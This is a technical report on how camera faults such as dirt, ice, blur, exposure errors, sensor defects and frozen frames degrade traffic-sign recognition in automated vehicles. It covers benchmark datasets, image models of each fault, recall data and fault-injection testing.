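# Robustness of traffic-sign recognition to camera failures in automated vehicles

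## How a vehicle reads a traffic sign and what counts as a camera fault

Traffic-sign recognition is the automatic reading of road signs from a vehicle's camera images. Carmakers have sold it since about 2008, at first for the round speed-limit signs on European roads. It is now used as a driver-assistance function in cars with a human driver and in automated vehicles, which have to obey the signs themselves. Both use a classifier, a program that has learned from many example images to tell signs apart. Classifiers make very few mistakes on good images, but a car's camera is exposed to frost, dirt and flying gravel for years, and its electronics can fail. Robustness here means how accurately the system reads signs when the camera delivers a bad image.

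### From the camera frame to the speed limit

As a car approaches a traffic sign, its camera produces a stream of still images, called frames. The camera used for the best-known German dataset took 25 frames a second at 1360 × 1024 pixels, so a car at 50 km/h would move a little over half a metre between frames. The sign is tiny at first. Signs in that dataset range from 15 × 15 pixels, under 0.02% of the frame, to 222 × 193 pixels, about 3%. According to the review *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a sign usually takes up less than 1% of an ordinary image.

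Software reads a sign in two steps, detection and recognition. Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) note in *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures* that researchers treat these as completely separate tasks. Detection searches the whole frame and draws a box around anything that looks like a sign. Recognition cuts that box out of the frame, scales it to a fixed size (48 × 48 pixels in one well-known system) and decides which sign it shows. The accuracy figures below are for recognition alone, so they apply only when detection has succeeded.

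The classifier is now usually a deep neural network, which is a long series of simple arithmetic operations on the pixel values, with a very large number of adjustable weights. During training, the network processes thousands of labelled images, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the correct labels would have scored slightly higher. No one programs in what a "5" looks like, so the network learns to use whatever features separated the classes in its training images. Those features may not separate the classes in other kinds of images, such as those taken through a film of ice.

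The classifier outputs a list of probabilities, one for each class of sign, which add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the answer, and that probability serves as the confidence score. For a 50 speed-limit sign, the list might be 0.96 for "50", 0.03 for "60" and a total of 0.01 for all other classes.

The scores in the list must add up to 1 over the known signs, normally with no entry for "cannot tell", so a network that receives an entirely black image will still rank some sign first. Even a high score does not guarantee that the answer is right. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, point out that these probabilities may be poorly calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 0.96 are not necessarily right 96% of the time.

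In the mildest case, the driver's display then shows the speed limit the vehicle has read. *Towards Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition through Sliding Windows* (Atif, Zoppi and colleagues, 2022) also mentions warnings to the driver and automatic slowing or braking. A driver can look at the road and ignore a wrong number on the display, but a speed controller needs further information to reject it.

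Recognizing a sign early leaves the vehicle more room to brake, but the sign looks small in early frames. According to the same paper, the image should improve as the vehicle approaches. Results from the German competition described below mostly support this. Every method did worst on the smallest images, but the algorithms also lost some accuracy on the largest ones, probably because a nearby sign moves across the frame fast enough to blur or appear twice.

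### Three datasets and their near-perfect scores

Much of the research on camera faults uses three public collections of sign images. All three group their images by physical sign, so researchers can test a classifier on a single image or on several images of the same sign.

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is the most widely used benchmark for this task. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues describe how they made it from about ten hours of daytime video, recorded on German roads in March, October and November 2010. They labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 signs, then discarded rare classes and signs with fewer than 30 images. From each remaining sign they kept 30 images, equally spaced along the approach, so that signs that cars pass slowly, such as stop signs, would not add many near-duplicates. The result is 51,840 images in 43 classes. All 30 images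 of a given sign are in either the training set or the test set, so a classifier cannot raise its test score by memorising individual signs.

BelgiumTSC came from a van with eight cameras on its roof that took images every metre, according to *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019). Unlike the German sequences, its sequences are not ordered in time, because each consists of three views of one sign taken at the same moment by different cameras. The Dataset of Italian Traffic Signs (DITS) has time-ordered sequences of 2 to 15 images, as the German collection does, and includes images taken at night and in fog.

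The image counts in this table come from the sliding-window study by Atif and colleagues. The accuracies come from the camera-failure study by Atif and colleagues. Each accuracy is the best that any of three common networks reached on single clean images, meaning unaltered images from a working camera.

| Dataset | Training images | Test images | Images per sign | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
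| GTSRB (Germany) | 39,210 | 12,570 | 30 | 99.35% |
| BelgiumTSC (Belgium) | 4,581 | 2,505 | 3 | 99.72% |
| DITS (Italy) | 7,500 | 1,159 | up to 15 | 96.03% |

These accuracies are for an easier task than the original German one. To compare the three countries, both studies merged the signs into nine broad categories by shape, colour and content. The German and Belgian sets each contain eight of these. Classifiers tend to confuse signs that look alike, but confusing two German signs in the same category does not count as an error here. The sliding-window study, which tried a wider range of methods on the same categories, even reports single-image classifiers with 100% accuracy on GTSRB.

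The classic reference for the full 43 classes is the competition that Stallkamp and colleagues held in 2011, which also measured human accuracy. They divided the 12,630 test images among 32 volunteers, who averaged 98.84%. Because some volunteers may have received harder images, the team then tried out eight candidates on 500 images and had the best one label the whole test set over several sessions. That person reached 99.22%. The winning entry, a committee of neural networks whose outputs are combined, reached 99.46%. Over the full test set, these accuracies correspond to roughly 68 mistakes for the committee, 99 for the best person and 147 at the volunteers' average. The best person was more accurate than every other algorithm in the comparison, including a single network that reached 98.31%.

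This result does not show that machines have read signs better than drivers since 2011, because the volunteers judged cropped images on a screen. Some images were tiny or very dark, though the program also displayed an enlarged copy and a contrast-enhanced one. A driver sees the sign grow over several seconds and knows what kind of road it stands on. The test conditions also made the task easier for the machine. *CURE-TSR* (2017), which introduced a rival dataset of deliberately difficult images, criticizes GTSRB and BelgiumTSC for containing few challenging conditions and not labeling the ones they have. The images were also already cropped so that the sign filled most of the picture.

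Stallkamp and colleagues traced more than 15% of the committee's mistakes to one physical sign, a diamond-shaped right-of-way sign. The committee misread about half of the images of that sign, the ones so overexposed that the yellow centre had mostly vanished. People generally have no trouble with this sign, because no other has its shape. So even in a "clean" dataset, a fair part of the few errors came from how the camera had captured the scene. The errors were also clustered. A classifier with an error rate of 0.54% per image can read hundreds of signs correctly and then misread another in frame after frame, rather than misreading every sign 0.54% of the time.

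### What counts as a camera fault

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues), a standard source for these terms, lists all three as threats to a dependable system. The car industry has its own definitions in the standard ISO 26262, which *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) summarises. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component or system fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one. A failure is the end of the intended behaviour.

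If a knock shifts the camera's lens out of focus, the shifted lens is the fault. The blurred pixels are an error, and so is the "80" that the classifier returns for a 30 sign. The failure occurs when the car adopts 80 as its limit. Each step can occur without causing the next. A few dead pixels in a corner of the frame, far from any sign, are a fault but do not affect recognition, and the classifier may still read a slightly blurred 30 correctly. Faults also differ in duration, and ISO 26262 distinguishes permanent, intermittent and transient ones. A transient fault may affect one frame and not the next ten, while a scratch on the lens is present for every sign until someone replaces the part.

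Whether a problem is called a "fault" or a "failure" also depends on the point of view. Many papers, including the one by Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues, use the term "camera failures". For the camera's manufacturer, a camera that delivers blurred images has failed, but for the carmaker this is a fault in one component, which the rest of the system may or may not tolerate.

A second distinction is between a camera that is broken and a camera that has reached its limits. ISO, the international standards body, covers them in different documents. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), the first part of ISO 26262, covers hazards from the malfunctioning behaviour of safety-related electrical and electronic systems. Examples include a dead row of pixels and a crash in the image signal processor, the chip that turns raw sensor data into a colour image. *Road vehicles — Safety of the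 intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, where everything works as built but the design is inadequate for the situation or the specification omitted that situation. Typical cases are low sun that washes out the image and raindrops on the lens. ISO 21448 expressly excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, as well as cybersecurity threats.

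Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults by origin and map them onto the two standards. Hardware, calibration and software faults are faults in the strict sense of ISO 26262, while environmental interference falls under ISO 21448. Synergistic faults, the remaining category, arise when several causes interact, and they often fall partly under each standard. The team calls all of these "faults" because they all corrupt what the vehicle perceives.

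This report uses "camera fault" in that wider sense, which is the sensible one for sign recognition. It covers any defect inside the camera, or interference from outside such as dirt, ice, rain or glare, that makes the camera deliver a wrong image. Atif and colleagues observe in their camera-failure study that a defective shutter or iris can turn a frame almost white, and so can the sun when it is directly ahead. The classifier receives only pixels, so it cannot tell the two causes apart from one such frame, and its answer will be equally bad in both cases. The difference still matters to the people responsible, because a workshop can replace a defective iris, but no repair will remove the sun's glare. A faded sign, or one behind a branch, is not a camera fault under this definition, because the camera still delivers an accurate image of what is in front of it.

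### Why some wrong readings are worse than others

A bad image can make the vehicle miss a sign. The detector may draw no box, or the camera may be blind and provide nothing to search. Gao and colleagues list missing output and missing input separately in their table of sign-recognition failures, but expect much the same effect from both: the vehicle may not respond to a sign that matters. The severity depends on the sign. A car that misses the end of a speed restriction drives too slowly for a while, but if it misses the 30 sign at the entrance to a village, it continues at the speed of the country road. The table also lists delay, because a correct answer that arrives late can be as useless as none.

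The opposite mistake is to find a sign where there is none, for example when the detector boxes a smear on the lens or a reflection. The classifier then labels the crop as a sign, because it divides all its probability among the sign classes it was trained on. If the label is "30" on a motorway, the car may brake for no reason that the driver behind can see. Gao and colleagues' table has no row for this case. Accuracy on the three datasets above does not measure false detections or missed signs either, because every image in those datasets is a ready-made crop of a real sign.

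Those datasets do measure the third kind of mistake, reading one sign as another, which has the most varied consequences. Gao and colleagues describe two such errors that were frequent in their experiments. Reading a speed limit of 20 as 70 could make a car drive at more than three times the permitted speed. Reading a school-crossing sign as a cycle-crossing sign does little harm, because both tell the driver to watch for vulnerable people ahead. *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023) estimates the costs of misreadings from things like fines and vehicle damage, and finds that mistaking a speed-limit sign for a stop sign is more expensive than mistaking it for a construction sign.

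Both of Gao and colleagues' examples are typical of the mistakes classifiers make. In the German competition, most methods mistook speed limits mainly for other speed limits and triangular danger signs for other danger signs, getting the shape right but the number or pictogram wrong. Such errors are often tolerable for danger signs but less so for speed limits, where the number is all the sign conveys.

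Plain accuracy doesn't measure how dangerous an error is. Stallkamp and colleagues weighted every misclassification equally, as did Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues when they measured the effect of camera faults, although some later work grades errors by severity. Two classifiers that each lose five percentage points of accuracy on frosted images can therefore differ a good deal in how dangerous they are, if one confuses deer warnings with curve warnings and the other confuses a speed limit of 20 with one of 70.

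## What each camera fault does to the image

In a vehicle camera, light passes through an outer window, a lens and a mosaic of tiny colour filters before reaching the image sensor, a silicon chip that converts light into numbers. The image signal processor turns those numbers into a colour picture, and a data link carries the picture to the computer that looks for signs. Each part has its own faults, which mostly look different from one another in the picture.

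*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) identifies 26 ways a forward-facing vehicle camera can fail. It uses failure mode and effects analysis, a standard method in reliability engineering in which the analyst lists every way each component can fail, establishes the cause and effect of each failure, ranks the failures by a combination of likelihood and severity, and then deals with the worst. Fourteen of the failure modes affect the lens, and seven of those can also damage the camera body. Six more arise in the image signal processor, four in the sensor, one in the colour filter and one in the electrics of the body.

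Seven of the 26 camera failures can leave the vehicle with no image, which a computer can easily detect. The rest leave an altered image, which the classifier will still label. Ceccarelli and Secci did not rank the failures by risk because they had no reference data to support credible ratings.

### Dirt, water and ice in front of the lens

A camera that reads signs usually looks through the windscreen, where the wipers can keep its view fairly clean. *WoodScape* (2019), which introduced a dataset from surround-view cameras, notes that their lenses are directly exposed to the weather and so get dirty easily. Much of the research on dirty lenses is about these cameras, so it describes harsher conditions than a sign-reading camera is normally exposed to.

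*WoodScape* divides lens deposits into opaque ones, typically mud and dust, and transparent ones, typically water and ice, though water often produces opaque patches too. Bad weather brings some deposits, such as snow and raindrops, but *SoildNet* (2019) lists mud, grass, oil, dust and sand as deposits that can appear in any weather. A water spray or an ultrasonic cleaner can remove dirt from the outside of the lens, according to *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022). Dirt inside the lens takes longer to remove and sometimes needs a specialist.

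The simplest model of a deposit is a weighted blend of two pictures:

I′ = (1 − α) · I + α · O

Here I is the clean image, I′ is the corrupted one, and O is an overlay, such as a picture of mud. The opacity α can vary from pixel to pixel. It is 0 where the glass is clean, 1 where the deposit hides the scene completely, and between 0 and 1 where the scene partly shows through.

Choosing α is the hard part, because a deposit on the glass looks different in the picture from how it looks to someone standing in front of the car. A speck of dust produces a large, faint, round shadow in the picture rather than a small black dot. Willson, Maimone and colleagues worked out the geometry for the cameras of NASA's Mars rovers in *An Optical Model for Image Artifacts Produced by Dust Particles on Lenses*.

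The light that reaches one pixel comes through the whole opening of the lens. Traced back to the glass just in front, it forms a cone about as wide as that opening. A speck narrower than the cone blocks only part of the light, so the pixel gets darker without going black. Neighbouring pixels have overlapping cones, so the same speck takes a little light from each of them. If the speck has diameter d, the lens opening has diameter a and the glass is a distance w in front of the lens, then approximately:

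share of light lost = (d / a)²

width of the shadow in pixels = f · a / w

The focal length f is in pixels. The second formula does not include the speck's size, so a bigger speck makes the shadow darker but barely wider, as long as the speck is much smaller than the opening.

Willson and colleagues tested this with particles of about 0.25, 0.5 and 1 mm on a window in front of a 24 mm lens. With a lens opening of 2.2 mm, the shadows measured 191 to 203 pixels across, and the model predicted 195. Halving the opening roughly halved the shadows. The formula gives light losses of about 1%, 5% and 21% for the three sizes. The team saw three levels of darkness, but the particles varied too much in size to check these percentages exactly.

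If a car's camera has a focal length of 1200 pixels and a 2 mm lens opening, and sits 60 mm behind the windscreen, a half-millimetre speck on the glass casts a shadow 40 pixels wide. The speck removes about 6% of the light, which should hardly matter for reading a sign. A bird dropping 10 mm across is wider than the lens opening, so it blacks out a core of about 160 pixels, with a soft border of 40 pixels on each side, enough to hide a sign completely. Moving the camera closer to the glass makes the shadows of small specks wider and softer. Eigen notes in *Restoring an Image* (2013) that the classic way to photograph through dirty glass is to put the camera right up against it, so that the dirt becomes too blurred to see.

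Dirt also adds light. Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, describe both effects in one equation, which in simplified notation is:

I′ = T · I + S

T is the share of the scene's light that gets through the deposit, and S is the stray light that the deposit sends towards the sensor. The blend above is the special case where T = 1 − α and S = α · O. Thin deposits scatter light from the surroundings, while thick ones reflect it off their surface, according to *Seeing through Unclear Glass* (2025). T and S vary smoothly across the picture because the deposit is far out of focus.

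Wherever T is above zero, the sign itself loses contrast but does not blur. Suppose a black numeral has a pixel value of 40 and its white background 200, on a scale from 0 to 255. With T at 0.5 and S at 80, these become 100 and 180, which halves the contrast but leaves the numeral's shape intact. Where T is zero, no processing of that one image can recover the sign.

Gu and colleagues simplified S further, to a fixed pattern for each dirty lens multiplied by the total light falling on it. To test this, they projected shifted checkerboards onto a scene. The black squares gave off no light, so any light the camera recorded there came from the dirt. Their model predicted the fully lit scene with a mean error of 0.6%. The same dirt therefore does more harm when more light falls on the lens. The simplification fails when the light is extremely uneven, though, as it probably is when the sun is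 low ahead of the car.

Some published models omit stray light. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a dataset of driving scenes with artificial obstructions, replaces the soiled region with a blurred copy of the scene behind it. This is reasonable for mist on the lens, but with a thick layer of mud, the image would show the mud instead of the scene.

Drops and cracks are harder to model because they bend light as well as blocking it. A raindrop acts as a small, badly shaped lens, so part of the sign can appear in the wrong place or upside down. Condensation, which forms when the outside temperature falls sharply, adds halos to the image. Ice can cover the outer surface so thickly that the camera records nothing useful, and can also crack the housing. Gravel thrown up by other vehicles can scratch or break the lens. According to Ceccarelli and Secci, the camera then keeps delivering images, but a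 scratch adds a line across them and a fracture adds a more complicated pattern.

Even a clean lens produces false light when it faces the sun. Reflections between its glass elements cause flare, a row of coloured spots that can cover details. Light that scatters repeatedly inside the camera causes veiling glare, which reduces contrast across the whole picture. *Veiling Glare in High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2007), a Stanford study, measured it in several digital cameras. In the equation above, veiling glare is a value of S that covers the entire frame, so it affects a sign even when the sun is far from it in the picture.

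### Focus, motion and exposure

A lens that is out of focus spreads the light of each point in the scene over a small patch. The mathematical model is convolution:

I′ = k ∗ I

The kernel k is a small grid of weights that add up to 1. Each new pixel is the weighted average of the old pixels around it. In the simplest kernel, the box blur that Ceccarelli and Secci used, all the weights are equal. The kernel of real defocus is closer to a disc, but the effect on a sign is similar. On a white background with pixel value 200, a box 9 pixels wide raises the darkest part of a long black stroke 3 pixels wide from 0 to 133. This removes two-thirds of the contrast, and strokes close together begin to merge.

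For objects more than a few metres away, a given focus error blurs each point into a patch of about the same size in pixels, whatever the distance. A 5-pixel blur covers a third of the width of a distant sign 15 pixels across, but hardly changes a sign 200 pixels across. A car with a slightly defocused camera can therefore still read signs, but it reads them later, when it is closer to them.

Ceccarelli and Secci say poor focus can result from heat, which can evaporate the lubricant in the lens's moving parts, or from a broken vibration-reduction mechanism. Both causes apply to cameras with autofocus or zoom, like a photographer's. A simple fixed-focus camera has none of these parts, though a shock or years of temperature changes can still shift its lens.

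Motion blurs the picture too, even when the lens is perfect. A sign that stands a distance X to the side and Z ahead appears f · X / Z pixels from the centre of the image. As the car approaches at speed v, Z shrinks and the sign slides outwards, faster and faster. While the sensor collects light for an exposure time t, the sign moves by:

smear = f · X · v · t / Z²

Suppose the focal length is 1200 pixels, the sign stands 4 m to the side, the car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the exposure lasts 10 milliseconds. For a sign 0.6 m wide, this gives:

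| Distance to the sign | Width of the sign in the image | Smear in the image | Smear measured on the sign itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 18 pixels | 0.75 pixels | 2.5 cm |
| 20 m | 36 pixels | 3 pixels | 5 cm |
| 10 m | 72 pixels | 12 pixels | 10 cm |

Halving the distance doubles the sign's width in the image but quadruples the smear. If the numeral's strokes are 5 cm wide, the smear at 10 m is twice the width of a stroke, so the largest image of a sign can be harder to read than a smaller one. This is consistent with the German competition, where algorithms lost some accuracy on the largest images. Beyond about 35 m, the smear is less than one pixel, and pixel size limits the detail.

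A working camera also produces this blur, but it becomes a fault when something makes the exposure too long. With a 30-millisecond exposure, the smear at 20 m grows to 9 of the sign's 36 pixels. A shorter exposure reduces the smear in proportion but lets in less light, so the picture gets darker and noisier.

Wrong exposure has causes of its own, such as a defective shutter, diaphragm or iris. The model multiplies every pixel by a gain g and then cuts off whatever falls outside the scale:

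I′ = clip(g · I), with values limited to 0–255

Overexposure harms the image mainly by cutting off pixel values at 255. In the earlier example, the numeral has a value of 40 and its background a value of 200. A gain of 3 raises the numeral to 120 and would raise the background to 600, but the background stops at 255. The sign is still readable. A gain of 7 puts both at 255, so the numeral disappears and no later correction can recover it. Underexposure is less harmful at first. A gain of 0.1 reduces the values to 4 and 20, which software can stretch apart again if noise has not swamped the difference of 16.

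### The colour filter and the sensor

The sensor's light-sensitive cells measure only brightness. To capture colour, manufacturers cover them with a Bayer filter, a mosaic with two green filters, one red and one blue over each 2 × 2 block of cells. Each cell therefore records one colour, and the processor estimates the other two from neighbouring cells.

If the colour filter fails, the picture has wrong colours or none. Ceccarelli and Secci represent this as a greyscale image, using the standard weights for human brightness perception (about 0.30 for red, 0.59 for green and 0.11 for blue). A strong red (RGB 200, 30, 30) then becomes a grey of 81 and a traffic-sign blue (30, 80, 180) a grey of 76, which are almost impossible to tell apart. Shapes and numerals survive, so a person could still read most signs, but a classifier may do worse if it has learned to rely on red borders and blue backgrounds.

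Faults in the sensor itself tend to stay at fixed places in the picture. A dead pixel, a cell that no longer responds, appears as a constant dark or bright dot. One such dot matters little in a large sign, but in a distant sign of 15 × 15 pixels it is one of only 225, and enlarging the sign to 48 × 48 for the classifier turns the dot into a block about 3 pixels wide. Whole rows or columns can also fail. Banding adds parallel horizontal or vertical lines, which are most visible in the dark parts of the picture. The laser of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light, can permanently damage the camera's chip and leave bright lines, but Ceccarelli and Secci consider this very rare.

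Dust can also settle on the sensor, for example when someone opens the camera for maintenance. The cone of light that forms each pixel has narrowed almost to a point there, so a speck that would cast a wide, faint shadow if it were on the windscreen can appear as a small, distinct spot.

Every sensor also produces noise, random variation in the pixel values that is different in each frame:

I′ = I + n

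In the usual model, n is a random number drawn for each pixel, with an average of zero. Its typical size, σ, sets how grainy the picture looks. When σ is 8, the numeral that differs from its background by 160 is still clear, but the grain obscures the underexposed one, which differs by only 16.

### The image signal processor and the data link

The image signal processor normally hides many weaknesses of the lens and sensor, but they become visible when one of its steps fails. Demosaicing fills in the colours missing from each pixel. Without it, each pixel has only one colour, and the picture looks coarse and greenish because half of the pixels are green. Without noise reduction, the picture stays grainy, and without sharpening, edges stay soft.

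The processor also corrects chromatic aberration, which arises because a lens bends different colours by different amounts. If that step fails, edges get coloured fringes, mostly purple. In Possenti and colleagues' examples, the fringes were a few pixels wide and appeared only at high-contrast edges near the border of the image. Signs move towards the border as the car approaches, so they pass through the affected area just when they are largest. Wide-angle lenses also need a correction for distortion, and if it fails, the middle of the image bulges. Wrong white balance tints the whole image warm or cool.

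Faults that occur after the camera captures an image can cause part of a frame to be lost or the frame to arrive late. Lost data leaves missing rows, missing blocks or an empty lower half, which removes any sign in that area but doesn't affect signs elsewhere in the frame. A late frame shows the road as it was earlier. Possenti and colleagues consider delays of one to eight frames, or 0.1 to 0.8 seconds for a camera that takes ten frames a second. At 25 m/s, the car travels 2.5 to 20 m in that time. The classifier may well read the sign correctly, but the vehicle receives the result that much later.

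A frozen stream is worse, because the last good frame keeps repeating. If that frame showed an empty road, the vehicle misses every sign from then on. If it showed a sign, the classifier keeps reading it, correctly and with high confidence, long after the car has passed it. The repeated image looks normal, and accuracy on single images does not measure this fault. Ceccarelli and Secci mention in passing that an image may freeze during processing, but their list does not include frozen or late frames.

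### Two ways to sort the faults

Ceccarelli and Secci sort faults by the part in which they appear, whereas the five categories of Possenti and colleagues go by origin. Those categories also cover lidar and radar, but the examples here are for cameras:

| Category | Examples | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cracked lens, dead pixels, banding, failed colour filter | Permanent, often getting worse |
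| Environmental | Rain, glare, condensation, dirt on the window | Often passing |
| Calibration | Drifting focus, wrong white balance, shifted mounting | Permanent, with a gradual or sudden start |
| Software | Missing demosaicing, lost rows, late or frozen frames | From a moment to the next restart |
| Synergistic | Cracked lens with condensation, shifted mounting with fog | A lasting fault that varies with a passing one |

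The two schemes classify some faults differently. Ceccarelli and Secci group poor focus with broken vibration reduction because both faults are in the lens and look similar in images. The newer scheme classifies drifting focus as a calibration fault and a broken vibration mechanism as a hardware fault. It also counts dust on the sensor as an environmental fault, while Ceccarelli and Secci count it as a sensor fault. The newer scheme is more useful for deciding whether to clean, recalibrate, restart or replace the camera.

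The main addition is the synergistic category, which covers combinations of faults. A crack in the lens may be harmless in dry weather, but it can let in moisture, which scatters light along the crack in patterns that change from minute to minute. Possenti and colleagues argue that such effects can look like natural changes in the scene, so a monitor built for single faults may miss them. In another combination, a delayed frame blends into the current one, so a moving object appears twice. The argument is plausible, but the team derived these combinations from the list of single faults and did not observe them on the road.

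The simple models also show how faults can make each other worse. In the order that light takes through the camera, they combine roughly into:

I′ = clip(g · (T · (k ∗ I) + S + n))

Suppose a film of dirt halves the light from the scene, and the camera's automatic exposure responds by doubling the gain. This restores the sign's normal brightness but also doubles the stray light and the noise, so the sign can be much harder to read even when the image's brightness is normal.

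### Lasting and passing faults

How long a fault lasts determines how many chances the vehicle has to read a sign. A lost frame spoils only one of the many images taken on the approach, while a defocused lens spoils them all. Condensation can last for minutes and dirt until the next cleaning, so either can affect every image of a given sign. Calibration faults can begin suddenly, after a knock or a faulty repair, or develop too gradually to notice in any one day's images.

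The size of the affected area also matters. Dirt, dead pixels and scratches stay in the same place in the frame while the sign moves. In the motion example, the centre of the sign is 120 pixels from the middle of the image at 40 m, 240 pixels at 20 m and 480 pixels at 10 m. A patch of dirt 40 pixels wide can cover the distant sign entirely and be well clear of it a second later. Ice over the whole window, lost colour and wrong exposure affect the sign wherever it is in the frame.

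Some faults are intermittent. WardsAuto describes a 2026 Ford recall over the module that processes camera images for several driver-assistance functions. The module can reset itself, more often when it has to track many moving objects at once, so this kind of fault is more likely in busy traffic than on a quiet test track. The resulting failure can be intermittent or persistent, sometimes with a "front camera fault" warning.

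### How often faults occur on the road

Safety recalls provide some numbers from the road, but these count vehicles that might have a defect, so they are not failure rates. In January 2025, Tesla recalled cars in which a circuit board could short out as the car started and cut off the rear-view image. NHTSA (2025), the US road-safety regulator, put the number of vehicles potentially affected at 239,382. According to Green Car Reports' *Tesla recalls over 230,000 vehicles due to rearview camera issue*, Tesla estimated that only 2% of them had the defect, which would be about 4,800 cars. The company had found 887 warranty claims and 68 field reports. WardsAuto gives an estimated defect rate of 1% for a Ford recall of analogue rear-view cameras.

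These percentages come from the manufacturers and cover only groups of vehicles already suspected of having a defect, so they do not apply to cars in general. They measure the share of cameras that have a defect, not how many hours of driving the defect affects.

Recalls do at least confirm that several faults on the theoretical lists happen in production cars:

- **Frozen and late frames:** Ford recalled 1,075,299 vehicles in 2025 because the rear-view image could lag, freeze or fail to appear, as reported in AP's *Ford Recalls More Than a Million Vehicles for Software Glitch*. NHTSA warned that a frozen image gives a false idea of where the vehicle is, according to CBS News. Ford knew of one minor crash and no injuries.
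- **Cloudy lenses:** NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 22V644* (2026) covers 277,040 Ford vehicles. By April 2026, almost three years after Ford began to notify owners, it had fixed 167,430 of them, or about 60%. A lasting fault can therefore stay on the road for years after the manufacturer has found it.
- **Water and debris inside the camera:** Honda recalled nearly 60,000 electric vehicles for this reason, according to CarPro's *Bloomberg report backup camera reliability a major problem*.
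- **Misaligned forward-facing cameras:** NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 22V334* (2026) lists only 32 vehicles.

Most of these cases concern rear-view cameras, which do not read signs. US law requires a working rear-view camera, so a blank screen alone can lead to a recall. The recall numbers therefore don't show whether rear cameras fail more often than front ones. Manufacturers also don't recall cars for muddy windscreens or low sun, so the numbers leave out nearly all environmental faults, which are probably far more common than broken electronics.

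## How camera faults are injected for testing

In fault injection, testers alter images from a working camera to look as if a faulty camera had taken them, then check how the classifier's answers change. They could instead test the effect of ice, for example, by driving in winter with an icy windscreen, but they would have to wait for the weather, label every new image, and guess how the same frames would have looked through clean glass.

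### From a clean image to an accuracy drop

The tester chooses a fault and a model of its effect on the image, then sets the severity. Blur, for example, can be modeled with an averaging kernel, and the kernel's width determines the severity. One fault at one severity is called a configuration. For video, the tester also chooses which frames the fault affects and whether its pattern changes from frame to frame.

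A program then applies the configuration to every clean image and saves the altered copies. The labels stay valid, because a 50 sign behind artificial mud is still a 50 sign. Finally, the classifier processes both sets and the tester compares the scores. Atif and colleagues express the result as:

accuracy drop = accuracy on corrupted images − accuracy on clean images

The best single network misread 46 of the Italian test set's 1,159 images when they were clean, an accuracy of 96.03%. If an injected fault raised that number to 150, accuracy would fall by 8.97 percentage points to 87.06%. Both scores come from the same signs, so the difference can't be due to one set having harder signs.

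Very small drops in score mean little, because altering an image can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. Ceccarelli and Secci injected faults into the input of six object detectors, programs that find cars in street scenes. Most of the detectors scored slightly higher under some fault than on clean images. One detector's score rose from 86.63% to 87.25% with dirt on the lens, which Ceccarelli and Secci attributed to random fluctuation.

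Testers can inject faults into stored images, into the camera of a simulated car, or into real equipment. Stored images are the cheapest option, and all the studies of sign classifiers described here use them.

### An earlier case study with all 43 classes

*Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) tested two sign classifiers with general image changes instead of models of particular camera parts. The German test images were rotated, shifted, rescaled and blurred, with added noise and changes to brightness, contrast and colour. Both networks distinguished all 43 German sign classes, with accuracies of 99.0% and 97.4% on clean images.

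The team measured robustness as the share of images that the network reads correctly in every tested version. If the tested range is all rotations up to 15 degrees, a single wrong answer at 11 degrees makes the image count as a failure. This measure is stricter than accuracy at one fixed severity, so the two are not comparable.

Both networks scored at least 93.9% for random noise, rotation and uniform changes in brightness. They did much worse when brightness varied across the image, as it does when shade falls on half a sign. Their training had included small rotations and colour changes, and the team thinks this partly explains which tests they passed. A good result in such a test therefore depends on the network's training as well as its design.

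Combined changes did more damage than single ones. The score was 94.7% for shifting the image and 93.0% for rescaling it, so at most 12.3% of the images failed one or both tests. With both changes together, the score fell to 85.5%, so 14.5% failed. At least 2.2% of the images must therefore have failed only the combined test, and a test that injects one fault at a time would miss them.

The hardest tests allowed slight changes to every pixel and searched for a combination that would make the network misread the sign. The network that had done better on clean images failed on almost every image. This search resembles a deliberate attack, and random camera noise is very unlikely to produce such a pattern.

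### The Florence test bed: 13 faults in 103 configurations

A group at the University of Florence built a test bed for camera faults. Atif and colleagues used it in their camera-failure study and again in a study of training methods, *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers* (Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2023).

The test bed builds on Ceccarelli and Secci's software library, which covers fewer faults than their list of 26 failure modes. They left out faults that produce no image, faults such as heat and sand that can alter an image in almost any way, and two that they considered very rare. They also merged faults that look alike, such as dirt on the lens and dust on the sensor. This left 15 faults, which they applied to full street scenes in 130 configurations. The sign test bed uses 13 of the 15, without lens flare and missing sharpening:

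| Fault | Configurations | How the software imitates it |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 36 | Overlaid pictures of dirt |
| Broken lens | 15 | Overlaid pictures of scratches and cracks |
| Blur | 11 | Averaging of neighbouring pixels, at different strengths |
| Missing noise reduction | 9 | Speckle noise at different strengths |
| Wrong brightness | 8 | Brightness factors from 0.1 to 15 |
| Dead pixels | 6 | Black lines, or 50 to 1,000 random black pixels |
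| Rain | 5 | Overlaid pictures of drops |
| Ice | 4 | Overlaid pictures of ice |
| Banding | 3 | Overlaid stripes |
| Condensation | 3 | Overlaid pictures of condensation |
| Failed colour filter | 1 | Conversion to greyscale |
| Uncorrected chromatic aberration | 1 | Coloured fringes and blurred edges |
| Missing demosaicing | 1 | One colour value per pixel |

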